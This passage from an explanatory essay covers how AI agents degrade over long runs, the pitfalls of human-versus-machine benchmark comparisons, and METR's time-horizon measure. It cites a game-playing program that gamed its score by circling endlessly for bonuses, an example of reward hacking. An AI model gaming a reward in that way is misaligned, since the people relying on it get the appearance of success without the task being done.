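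Models that reason before answering did far better. With several additions in a single turn, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps and get the right total at least 80% of the time. If its errors were independent, that would be about one mistake in 9,750 steps. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Sinha and colleagues note that people usually improve at a task with practice, but they didn't test people on this one, and few people could add up 2,000 numbers without a mistake.

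Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found a much steeper decline on a task closer to real work. The model had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time with a tool, so it couldn't plan the route in advance. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
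| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 attempts per cell. Mittal's projections for longer tasks also look unreliable. They start from an average accuracy of 61% per step, which would give a 2% chance of completing eight steps, but the paper gives 42%. The measured collapse is still too large to be chance, and other studies have found similar ones. The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% on short versions of a task to below 10% when the same task came after a long history.

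These controlled experiments mostly used models that are now a year or more old, and Mittal's date largely from 2024. Evidence about current models on very long runs is less direct. In TasteVal, each attempt at an AI research problem could last up to 120 hours, and Claude Opus 5.5 was still 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts. Long runs evidently don't ruin a current model's work. But this result can't show whether the model's decisions got worse during a run, because it doesn't compare late decisions with early ones.

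### Why quality falls within a run

A model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In a long run, the window fills up with old plans, error messages and file contents. Even before it is full, models often make poor use of information in the middle. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists typical symptoms: the agent retries approaches it has already noted as failures, forgets which files it has read, and gives shorter and less coherent answers.

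A model's mistakes also make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues showed this by rewriting the record of a model's earlier answers. When they made all the answers correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more new errors the models made. A likely reason is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most probable way, and the most probable continuation of a series of wrong answers is another wrong answer. Making the models larger didn't help, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every previous answer in the record was wrong.

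Long runs can fail suddenly rather than deteriorate gradually. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors cluster on a few hard steps. An agent may do well for an hour, then fail at one of these steps and never recover. Averaged over many runs, such failures would look like a gradual decline, just as averaged practice curves can hide what happens in individual cases.

Summaries cause a different kind of loss. When the context window gets too full, the harness usually has the model summarise its work so far and then discards the original. If each summary kept 95% of the details that will matter later, ten rounds of summarising would leave about 60% of the earliest ones. The lost details might include a user's instructions, such as not to delete anything.

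In Mittal's results, success fell faster with the number of steps when the software shortened the record than when the model could see all of it. But Sinha and colleagues found that removing old turns helped models that didn't reason first. The tasks may explain the difference. To keep a running total, a model needs only the latest total and the list of numbers, so the old turns added only their errors. On Mittal's tasks, the discarded text apparently contained work that the model still needed.

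### What restores performance

Engineers have several ways to reverse the decline. They can start a new run with a short description of the work so far, or have the agent keep notes in files and reread them. They can also give parts of the job to other agents, each with an empty context window, that return only their conclusions. Checking each step catches errors before they spread, and if one gets through, engineers can restore a copy of the run saved before the error.

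Good memory management can greatly improve a model's performance. GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a harness that kept its reasoning and summarised long records. The summaries did little harm in that case, so how much information they lose depends on the task and on how well the model writes them.

The decline resembles human fatigue in that errors become more common the longer the work goes on, and a fresh start helps. But the cause is in the text the model is reading, and the model itself is unchanged. An agent that pauses overnight with the same context will do no better in the morning, whereas deleting the misleading part of the context improves its work at once. By contrast, a night's sleep restores people's performance and leaves most of their memories in place. So although AI systems can do worse work in the tenth hour than in the first, they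 do not get tired if fatigue means a decline that rest reverses.

### 168 hours a week against 40

A week has 168 hours, and a full-time employee works about 40 of them. A machine that runs all the time is available for 168/40 = 4.2 times as long, ignoring differences in speed and quality. If the employee takes six weeks off a year for holidays and illness, the factor rises to about 4.7. If the machine spends a quarter of its time repeating failed attempts, the original factor of 4.2 falls to 3.15.

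Only a small part of this advantage comes from a biological limit. A person who is awake for 15.84 hours a day, the threshold that Van Dongen and colleagues estimated, is awake for about 111 hours a week. Sleep therefore accounts for a factor of 168/111, or about 1.5. The remaining factor of 2.8 comes from the length of the working week, which is set by law and custom and leaves people time for other things.

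The extra hours are useful only if the system can work during them. A system that reviews contracts at three in the morning may have to wait until nine for a lawyer to answer its question. An employer who needs cover around the clock can also hire four or five people to work in shifts, as hospitals do. They will have to hand over several times a day, and details can get lost each time, much as they do when an agent summarises its own work.

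## When a comparison between people and machines is valid

A large language model that loses track of a running total can often still add. Sinha and colleagues showed this by correcting the earlier answers in the model's record. Cognitive scientists would say that the model's performance (what it did on the test) was poor but its competence (the underlying capacity the test should reveal) was intact.

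Noam Chomsky introduced to linguistics the distinction between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (how the speaker uses that knowledge). A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has made a slip. Someone who can't follow a Mandarin sentence because they have never learned Mandarin lacks the knowledge. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers who compare people with machines have mostly neglected this difference.

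Psychologists who study infants and animals have to distinguish what their subjects know from what they can physically do. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore had them watch puppet shows, and the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, which showed that they knew more than their behaviour suggested. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, but even without the need to speak, he learned only some words and short phrases and no grammar.

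### Human limits for machines, and machine limits for people

Firestone proposes treating machines the same way. Researchers can give a machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each.

His example of a machine with human limits concerns adversarial images, which are altered slightly so that an image-recognition network mislabels them. People often can't see the alteration, and some researchers took this as evidence that people and networks process images in completely different ways. But a network reads the exact numbers in the image file, while a person sees the image on a screen and is limited by both the screen and the eye. Some alterations are too small for an ordinary 8-bit display to show.

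In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues added a model of the human retina to the input of several networks and looked for image alterations that would still fool them. To make these networks classify a cat as a dog, they had to add features that also look doglike to people. People who saw the altered picture briefly also tended to call it a dog. Part of the apparent difference between human and machine vision therefore came from the eye. Because the exposures were short, the result applies only to first impressions, and Firestone accepts that it won't explain every adversarial image.

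The reverse experiment gave people a machine's limits. Some networks confidently label patterns of bars and swirls as a "crossword puzzle". People wouldn't say that, but they are free to say "grey bars on a swirly background", while the network has to pick from a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone showed people the same patterns and asked them to choose between the network's label and others drawn at random from its list, such as "bagel" or "starfish". People chose the network's label more often than they would have by chance.

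This test is easy to pass, because an image needs only a faint resemblance to a crossword for people to choose that label over "starfish". The experiment shows that the network's answers aren't arbitrary, but people who picked "crossword puzzle" didn't believe they were looking at one. The network had no way to indicate that an image only resembled a crossword, so we can't tell from its answer whether it could have made that distinction.

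A fair test may need different materials for people and machines. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks below a critical size, when they abruptly fail. Neural networks seemed to decline gradually on patches that researchers had selected by testing people. When Christina Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing the network instead, it also failed abruptly.

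A difference that survives such adjustments is more likely to be real. In 2018 Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not reliably above chance after a million. Blurry vision couldn't explain the gap, and both sides had the same two answers to choose from. The comparison was fair at the time, but the result is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns a type of network from the 2010s.

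### An idealised picture of people

Machines can also fare badly in a comparison because researchers overrate people. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this bias "anthropofabulation". It combines the assumption that human behaviour defines intelligence with an exaggerated idea of how well humans perform. Buckner first described the bias as a problem in research on animals, where children sat on a caregiver's lap during tests while chimpanzees faced strangers through Plexiglas.

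Critics of neural networks complain that nobody can tell why a network made a decision. People give reasons for their decisions, but they may be inventing them. In choice-blindness experiments, people choose one of several options and the experimenter secretly hands them a different one. Most then explain why they picked the option they had rejected. Critics also point to a program that "won" a boat-racing game by circling forever to collect bonuses. Buckner replies that human players of *Fallout 4* spent twelve hours at a stretch building and dismantling copper statues because the game awarded points for it.

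Buckner is less convincing on how much experience people need. Critics count a child's ten minutes with a new toy as one example, while Buckner suggests tens of thousands. He puts human vision at 10 to 12 images per second, which gives about 7,000 in ten minutes, and he gets the rest by counting memories that the brain replays during sleep. But successive glimpses of a toy are almost identical, so his count probably overstates the child's experience about as badly as the critics' count understates it.

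Buckner's argument removes some bad reasons for denying that networks think like people, but he doesn't claim to have shown that they do. It also leaves room for the opposite mistake of giving a machine too much credit for passing a test. In one kind of language test, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. Some programs did surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence, so they couldn't have been working out what it implied. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) explain in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that the workers who wrote the test had often put a word such as "not" into the false sentences, so a program could score well by spotting negations.

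### A review of 115 human baselines

In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They used a checklist, which they had developed from research on measurement, for designing, carrying out and reporting a baseline. They concluded that most comparisons between people and AI systems are not very trustworthy. According to the paper's lay summary, many studies test too few people, and others give people and AI systems tasks that are not really the same.

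*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, lists what developers should disclose about a human baseline:

- the number of participants, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them
- the participants' results, and an explanation if the developer summarises them differently from the model's
- the conditions, including what resources participants could use
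- any differences between the human test and the AI test

A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement. Disclosure lets readers check seven conditions to work out which claims the comparison supports, but it can't fix a bad comparison.

### The same task and information

In 2016 researchers at Google wrote that their translation system came close to average bilingual translators on some test sets. Two years later, after their judges had rated sentences one at a time, researchers at Microsoft announced that their Chinese–English system was "at human parity when compared to professional human translators" (quoted in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, 2018).

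Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, had professional translators compare the same machine translations with the same human ones, without saying which was which. Each judge rated both single sentences and whole news articles, but never the same text in both forms. These were their verdicts on which translation conveyed the meaning better:

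| Judges saw | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

The difference for single sentences could easily be due to chance, but the human lead on whole articles was statistically significant. In one article, the system translated the name of a Hong Kong festival as "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A judge who sees only one of these sentences can't notice the inconsistency. The human translators had worked on an article, but the original test didn't measure the coherence of their translation across sentences.

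The choice of texts also helped the machine. Half of the Chinese texts in Microsoft's test had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that the evidence for parity disappeared when they used only texts originally written in Chinese.

### Time, tools and practice

SQuAD, a reading test from 2016, asks people and programs to find the answer to a question in a paragraph of Wikipedia. The organisers advised the human workers to complete five questions in two minutes. The programs had trained on tens of thousands of questions from the same collection. By 2023 the best program outscored people by 8.3 percentage points on exact matches.

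An exact match requires the same words as the answer key, so "in 1998" might be marked wrong if the key has "1998". A program learns from training which form the answer key uses, while a worker with no practice has to guess. Some of the 8.3 points may therefore measure familiarity with the answer key rather than reading ability.

Researchers usually cannot match practice exactly, because they cannot give a person a language model's training or remove that training from the model. They can still give people practice questions and feedback, and report how much time, help and preparation the people and the model each had. Readers can then judge whether the differences matter for the claim.

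### A described group of adequate size

In February 2015, researchers at Microsoft reported that their image-recognition network had surpassed human-level performance on ImageNet, a test with a thousand categories of object. The network was wrong on 4.94% of images. The human figure, 5.1%, came from one person who had first practised on 500 images. A second person, who had practised less, was wrong on 12%. Narrowly beating one well-prepared person was impressive, but two people are far too few to describe human ability.

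Two groups of professionals can also differ in accuracy on the same task. In 2016 Microsoft found that professional transcribers got 5.9% of words wrong on one set of recorded telephone calls and 11.3% on a harder set. Its speech-recognition system did about equally well on both, and Microsoft announced human parity. The next year, IBM reported error rates of 5.1% and 6.8% on the same sets for the transcribers it had hired. On the harder calls, Microsoft's system had therefore matched Microsoft's transcribers but made over 50% more errors than IBM's transcribers.

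The number of people a baseline needs depends on how much their performance varies and how large a difference the researcher wants to detect. Two people may be enough to show that calculators multiply faster than people, but they can't establish a difference of 0.16 percentage points.

### Motivated participants

SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tests from 2019, took some of its human scores from earlier studies. On one reading task, crowdworkers earned an average of $3.60 an hour and scored 91.7, while the best program later scored 96.4. Workers on six other tasks earned $23.75 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered the first group's score, but nobody repeated the task at higher pay to check.

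Circumstances can also change how well people perform. Feedback on accuracy almost stopped the vigilance decrement in the students Robison and colleagues tested, and radiologists missed far fewer cancers in a test session than during normal work. A bored crowdworker's score is therefore a poor estimate of what people can do when they try, though it may be a good estimate of what bored crowdworkers do.

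### The same scoring

How answers are combined can affect a human score more than who gives them. On one SuperGLUE task, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, "human performance" was the average of individual scores, 80%. On most of the other tasks, it was the score of a majority vote. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. Real people tend to get the same questions wrong, so the true gain would be smaller.

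Errors in the answer key can also favour one side. A question in another SuperGLUE task asks which factors change the motion of an object. The key marks "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as wrong. A careful reader could match the key on both answers only by mistake, but a program might benefit if the key's errors followed a pattern that also appeared in its training data. On the related GLUE tests, when researchers kept only the questions on which five people had all agreed, the gap between people and programs widened by more than 3 points on average, apparently because unclear instructions and ambiguous questions had lowered people's scores.

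When people do the scoring, their expertise matters. Läubli and colleagues had two professional translators and three language-technology researchers rank human and machine translations. The professionals clearly preferred the human translations. The researchers favoured them by little more than a third as much, and their preference was not statistically significant. Five judges provide only modest evidence, but the result fits other studies in which non-experts were more lenient towards machine translation.

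### Variation on both sides

In early 2021 a Microsoft model called DeBERTa reached 90.3 on SuperGLUE, an uncertain half-point lead over the human baseline of 89.8. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cautioned that the higher average did not mean AI had surpassed people on every task.

On seven of the ten tasks, people answered only 3% to 40% of the questions that the programs answered. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading task, they answered 100 of 3,245 questions and got 89% right. With so few questions, chance alone could move that score by about 6 percentage points in either direction. The five leading programs in 2023 scored between 90.5% and 92.4%, all within that margin, so people might have been better than every one of them.

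A single human score does not show how much people differ. Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing every participant's answers, so that others can calculate the best, worst and typical scores. The choice of reference person can change the result, as when ARC Prize moved its baseline from the second-best player to the median. Machine results need to be published individually too, because scores can vary with the wording of the prompt and from one run to the next.

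### A test of the ability claimed

Even when a test is otherwise fair, a program can pass it without having the ability the test is named for. BART, a language model from 2019, answered 76% of the questions correctly in one part of a general-knowledge test, but less than 2% of those where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data. The high score measured its memory for particular questions, which is useful if users ask them again, but not its ability to answer new ones.

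Researchers can detect such shortcuts by removing information that a real solution would need, as with the program that never saw the first sentence, or by writing new questions on which the shortcut fails. Tests of people need these checks less often, because we usually know how people read. But this familiarity can mislead us, because people also memorise answers to past examination papers.

### Translation in 2026

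Although the 2018 parity claim was flawed, machine translations have since outranked human ones in some comparisons. In annual competitions run by the Conference on Machine Translation, judges mark each error in human and machine translations of the same texts. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, report that the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 it did not rank first in any of the three pairs. The two human translations for English–German came sixth and ninth of 19 entries. The human translation came eighth of 15 for English–Spanish and second of 15 for Japanese–Chinese. Across all nine pairs, judges found errors in 19% to 87% of the human segments.

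These results show that several programs translated those texts better than the translators the organisers had hired. They don't show how the programs compare with the best translators, or with the same translators given more time. The rating method also matters, because under a different scheme in the wider 2024 competition, human translations were in the top group for seven of eleven language pairs.

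The competition has since adopted much of what its critics asked for. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) describes an evaluation with professional judges, whole documents and harder texts.

*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test with the opposite result. Hundreds of volunteers submitted texts that leading models translate badly, such as "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Several models translated this into Czech with a word for female nurses, although the men's record shows that both are men. Another AI model checks each translation against rules supplied with the text. Human translations pass about 99% of the time, compared with about 42% for the best of 29 models.

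People did well on this test by design, because the organisers accepted a text only if its human translation passed and at least eight of ten models failed. The test therefore reveals machines' weaknesses but can't be used to estimate how well they translate ordinary text. It also breaks the condition of equal information, because the person who translated each text had also written the rules.

Zouhar and colleagues checked how much this mattered by asking 22 bilingual people to rate a sample of the translations out of 100, first without seeing the rules and then with them:

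| | Human translations | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Rated without the rules | 81.4 | 77.0 |
| Rated with the rules | 90.8 | 68.1 |

The human translations were ahead in both cases, by 22.7 points when the judges had rules and by 4.4 when they had to find the problems themselves. The rules may have drawn their attention to serious errors they had missed, or made them care about details they would otherwise have ignored. The AI judges, which were given no rules, all rated the best model's translations above the human ones. Anyone relying on them would have concluded that machines were ahead, even though the texts had been chosen because machines fail on them.

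The competition results and the Last Translation Benchmark don't contradict each other, because a machine can translate most news articles better than a hired translator and still make mistakes about nurses that a translator would avoid by noticing the word "men's".

### Whether to equalise limits at all

Zouhar and colleagues also gave the rules to the models, whose average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. It rose only to 13% when the models had to write their own rules first. They could usually produce the right translation but hadn't identified what was difficult about the text. The figure that best describes their ability depends on the question. Someone who pastes a letter into a translation app has no rules to give it, so 7.3% describes what that person would get on texts like these. A researcher deciding what to improve learns more from the difference between 7.3% and 89.8%.

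Researchers must also decide whether to limit a machine's speed and memory. If they are studying strategy or mechanism, they have to remove any advantage that could produce the same result without the ability in question. DeepMind tried to do this by capping how fast AlphaStar could play.

Limiting a machine to human speed makes no sense if the question is what it will do in the world. A company choosing between a translator and a program cares about quality, price and delivery time. Slowing the program down in a test would understate its effect, because it will run at full speed on the job. The same goes for a security team that wants to know whether an AI system could break into its network. Even if the system fails at human speed, it may succeed when a real attacker runs it at full speed.

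Researchers who equalise a comparison also have to decide which limits are part of the ability and which are outside it. Chomsky treats working memory as outside our knowledge of grammar, so a person who gets lost in a long, nested sentence still counts as knowing the rules. By the same reasoning, a language model that fails to follow an instruction because the document is long still counts as able to follow instructions. Excusing one but not the other would be inconsistent. Buckner warns that people understand competence in different ways, so a disagreement about what matters can look like a disagreement about facts. Phrases such as "real understanding" or "genuine understanding" are often a sign of this.

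If every failure could be excused, no test could show that an ability was missing. Firestone proposes removing the suspected obstacle and seeing whether the behaviour changes. This works only if the change would not also help those who lack the ability. Teaching Nim signs gave him a way to express grammar without teaching him any. A rule that tells a translator to render "babka" as a pastry supplies the answer, so a model that then passes may not have known the word. Some of the models' rise to 89.8% came from this kind of help, so the figure overstates what they could do with just a hint to look more carefully.

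Where possible, researchers should run the test with and without the limit and publish both results, as ARC Prize does for its two kinds of harness. The difference shows how much the limit affects the score, and readers can use whichever result fits their question.

### Which conditions each claim needs

Every comparison needs a described group of people, fair scoring and a measure of variation. Without these, even a claim about who scored higher is unreliable. Whether the other conditions apply depends on what the comparison is for.

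| Claim | What it needs | What can remain unequal |
|---|---|---|
| The system beat these people on this test | The same questions and scoring, a described group, variation on both sides | Time, tools and practice, if declared |
| The system does a job better than the people who do it | Typical work with its full context, and motivated workers with their usual time and tools | The machine's speed, memory and training |
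| The system is the better strategist or reader | A test that shortcuts can't pass, with no advantage that could replace the ability | Anything that doesn't help on the test |
| The system works in the same way as people | Similar successes and errors after adjusting for differences in input and permitted answers | Hardware |
| One side lacks an ability | Removal of every plausible obstacle for the side that failed | Advantages of the side that succeeded, if they can't explain the failure |
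| No person could ever match the system | A calculated bound on human performance, which no sample of people can provide | – |

An unfair comparison can still be informative if the side with the advantage loses. For example, professional StarCraft players beat early programs that had no limit on how fast they could act.

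## Human working time as a measure of AI capability

An AI system can beat people at both translation and programming, but its scores on the two have no common scale. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a scale based on hours of human work. A system's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's graph of time horizons against release dates has become one of the best-known charts in AI, and many forecasts depend on it.

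### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR uses tasks that software can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. The ordinary average would be two and a half hours, because it gives more weight to very slow attempts.

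The AI system then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the passes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon (the human time at which *p* is 50%), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by the same factor, so the logarithm of the odds falls linearly with the logarithm of human time.

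Suppose a system passes 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20% of its attempts at 4-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:4, a factor of 16, while the human time doubles four times. Each doubling therefore halves the odds, so they are 2:1 at half an hour and 1:1 at one hour. The system's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon is one hour, although it has never attempted a one-hour task. Real results don't lie exactly on such a curve, so METR uses the curve that fits them best.

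A one-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is for people, not how long the system works. METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Stringing short tasks together does not lengthen the horizon. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

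The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. METR's example is GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From seconds to a work week

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds. In its first analysis, METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since then.

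In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. These are some of the 50% horizons before and after the change:

| Model | Original tasks | Version 1.1 | Confidence interval, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min |
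| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min |

GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% although the model was the same, mainly because METR had changed the tasks. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones.

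By early 2026, the best models could do most of METR's tasks, which made their horizons hard to estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but decided by March that this was much too conservative. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

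*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on November 20, 2026, added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These two figures are consistent, since a horizon of 12 hours in February would grow to 46 hours after seven months at that rate, compared with 24 hours if it doubled every seven months.

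The models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

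Press accounts differ on how close the best models came to METR's bar. Faisal writes that none cleared it, while Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish because no program can mark the answers.

### How reliable the human times are

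A time horizon depends on the human times as much as on the AI's results, and the human times are least reliable for long tasks. In version 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 times were estimates. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set also had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could have improved its model's horizon by training on similar material, even by accident. A commenter replied that the trend is also supported by six years of earlier results and by similar trends in other data sets.

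METR times skilled people on projects they have never seen before. It compares them to new hires or freelancers, and thinks they probably take longer than an expert would in a familiar job. An AI system with a two-hour time horizon may therefore be able to do only tasks that an established employee finishes in much less than two hours.

Dropping the failed attempts has the opposite effect. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* explains that testers could abandon a task when they weren't making progress, and that METR mostly stopped them after eight hours. Suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish, in 2 and 4.5 hours, and two who would have needed 12 hours each give up. The geometric mean of the two successful times is 3 hours, but for all four people it would be 6. An AI system that solves this task gets credit for 3 hours of work, although a typical tester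 would need about 6.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on the forum LessWrong on November 29, estimated how much such problems matter. Accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If all the human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

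The doubling time is stable because an error that affects all tasks equally changes every model's horizon by the same factor, which leaves the growth rate unchanged. When horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of 47% is equivalent to only two months of progress, and an error by a factor of 2.3 is equivalent to a little over four.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. If the measured times were right for 5-minute tasks but half what they should be for 8-hour tasks, a measured rise in the horizon from 5 minutes to 8 hours would really be 7.6 doublings instead of 6.6, and the true doubling time would be about 13% shorter than the measured one. METR's estimates for the tasks it never timed could be wrong in either direction.

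### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

METR's logistic curve assumes that doubling the human time always makes a task harder for an AI system by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumed. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

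This probably exaggerated progress in 2023 and 2024, when the leading models passed through that range, but it can't explain the growth since then. In version 1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled every 3.7 months, and all of that growth was above the easy range.

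METR's choice of 50% is also open to question, because people fail too, and more often on long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's testers. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The measure has the advantage of comparing models directly with people, but its results are fragile. As a model's success curve gets close to the human one, a slight change in either can move their crossing point by hours. The human failures also include people who gave up or ran out of time, so the human curve partly reflects how METR ran and paid for the sessions.

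### Ord's constant failure rate

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why AI systems fail more often on longer tasks. If a system has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time, its success rate has a half-life, like a radioactive element:

p = 2^(−t/h)

A system with a one-hour horizon would succeed at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. These rates follow from the formula that Sinha and colleagues use for a chain of steps, with minutes in place of steps. By the same formula, the 80% horizon would be log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon.

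METR publishes both horizons, so anyone can check the prediction. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of LessWrong comments, lists several of the 80% figures. The figures below are those METR first published, except for GPT-4's figures and Claude Opus 4's 50% horizon, which come from later tables.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36 s | 10 s | 28% |
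| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 37 s | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 20 min | 23% |
| o3 | 92 min | 20 min | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 63 min | 7% |
| Ord's model | any | | 32% |

All six shares are below Ord's prediction, and Claude Opus 4.6's share is less than a quarter of the predicted value. The models fail at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would imply, given how well they do on long ones.

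A mixture of tasks could produce this pattern even if Ord is right about each task. Suppose a system has a half-life of 4 hours on half of the tasks and 15 minutes on the other half. Its overall success rate would fall to 80% for tasks of about 10 minutes and to 50% for tasks of about 45 minutes. The first length is 22% of the second, the same ratio as for o3. Tasks do differ this much, as GPT-5's results show. Among tasks of similar length, it always solved a third and never solved another third.

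The pairs are also an imperfect test because METR gets both horizons from one curve. METR (2026) explains that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately, so a model that improves on very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. This can happen even if the model does no worse on short tasks, because the new successes flatten the whole curve. It may partly explain the low figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

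The published pairs therefore rule out a single failure rate for all tasks, but each task could still have its own constant rate. To test that, researchers would need tasks they can lengthen without changing anything else. The answer matters most to users who need high reliability. For GPT-5, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of 2 minutes, while METR's curve gives about 30 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

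### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

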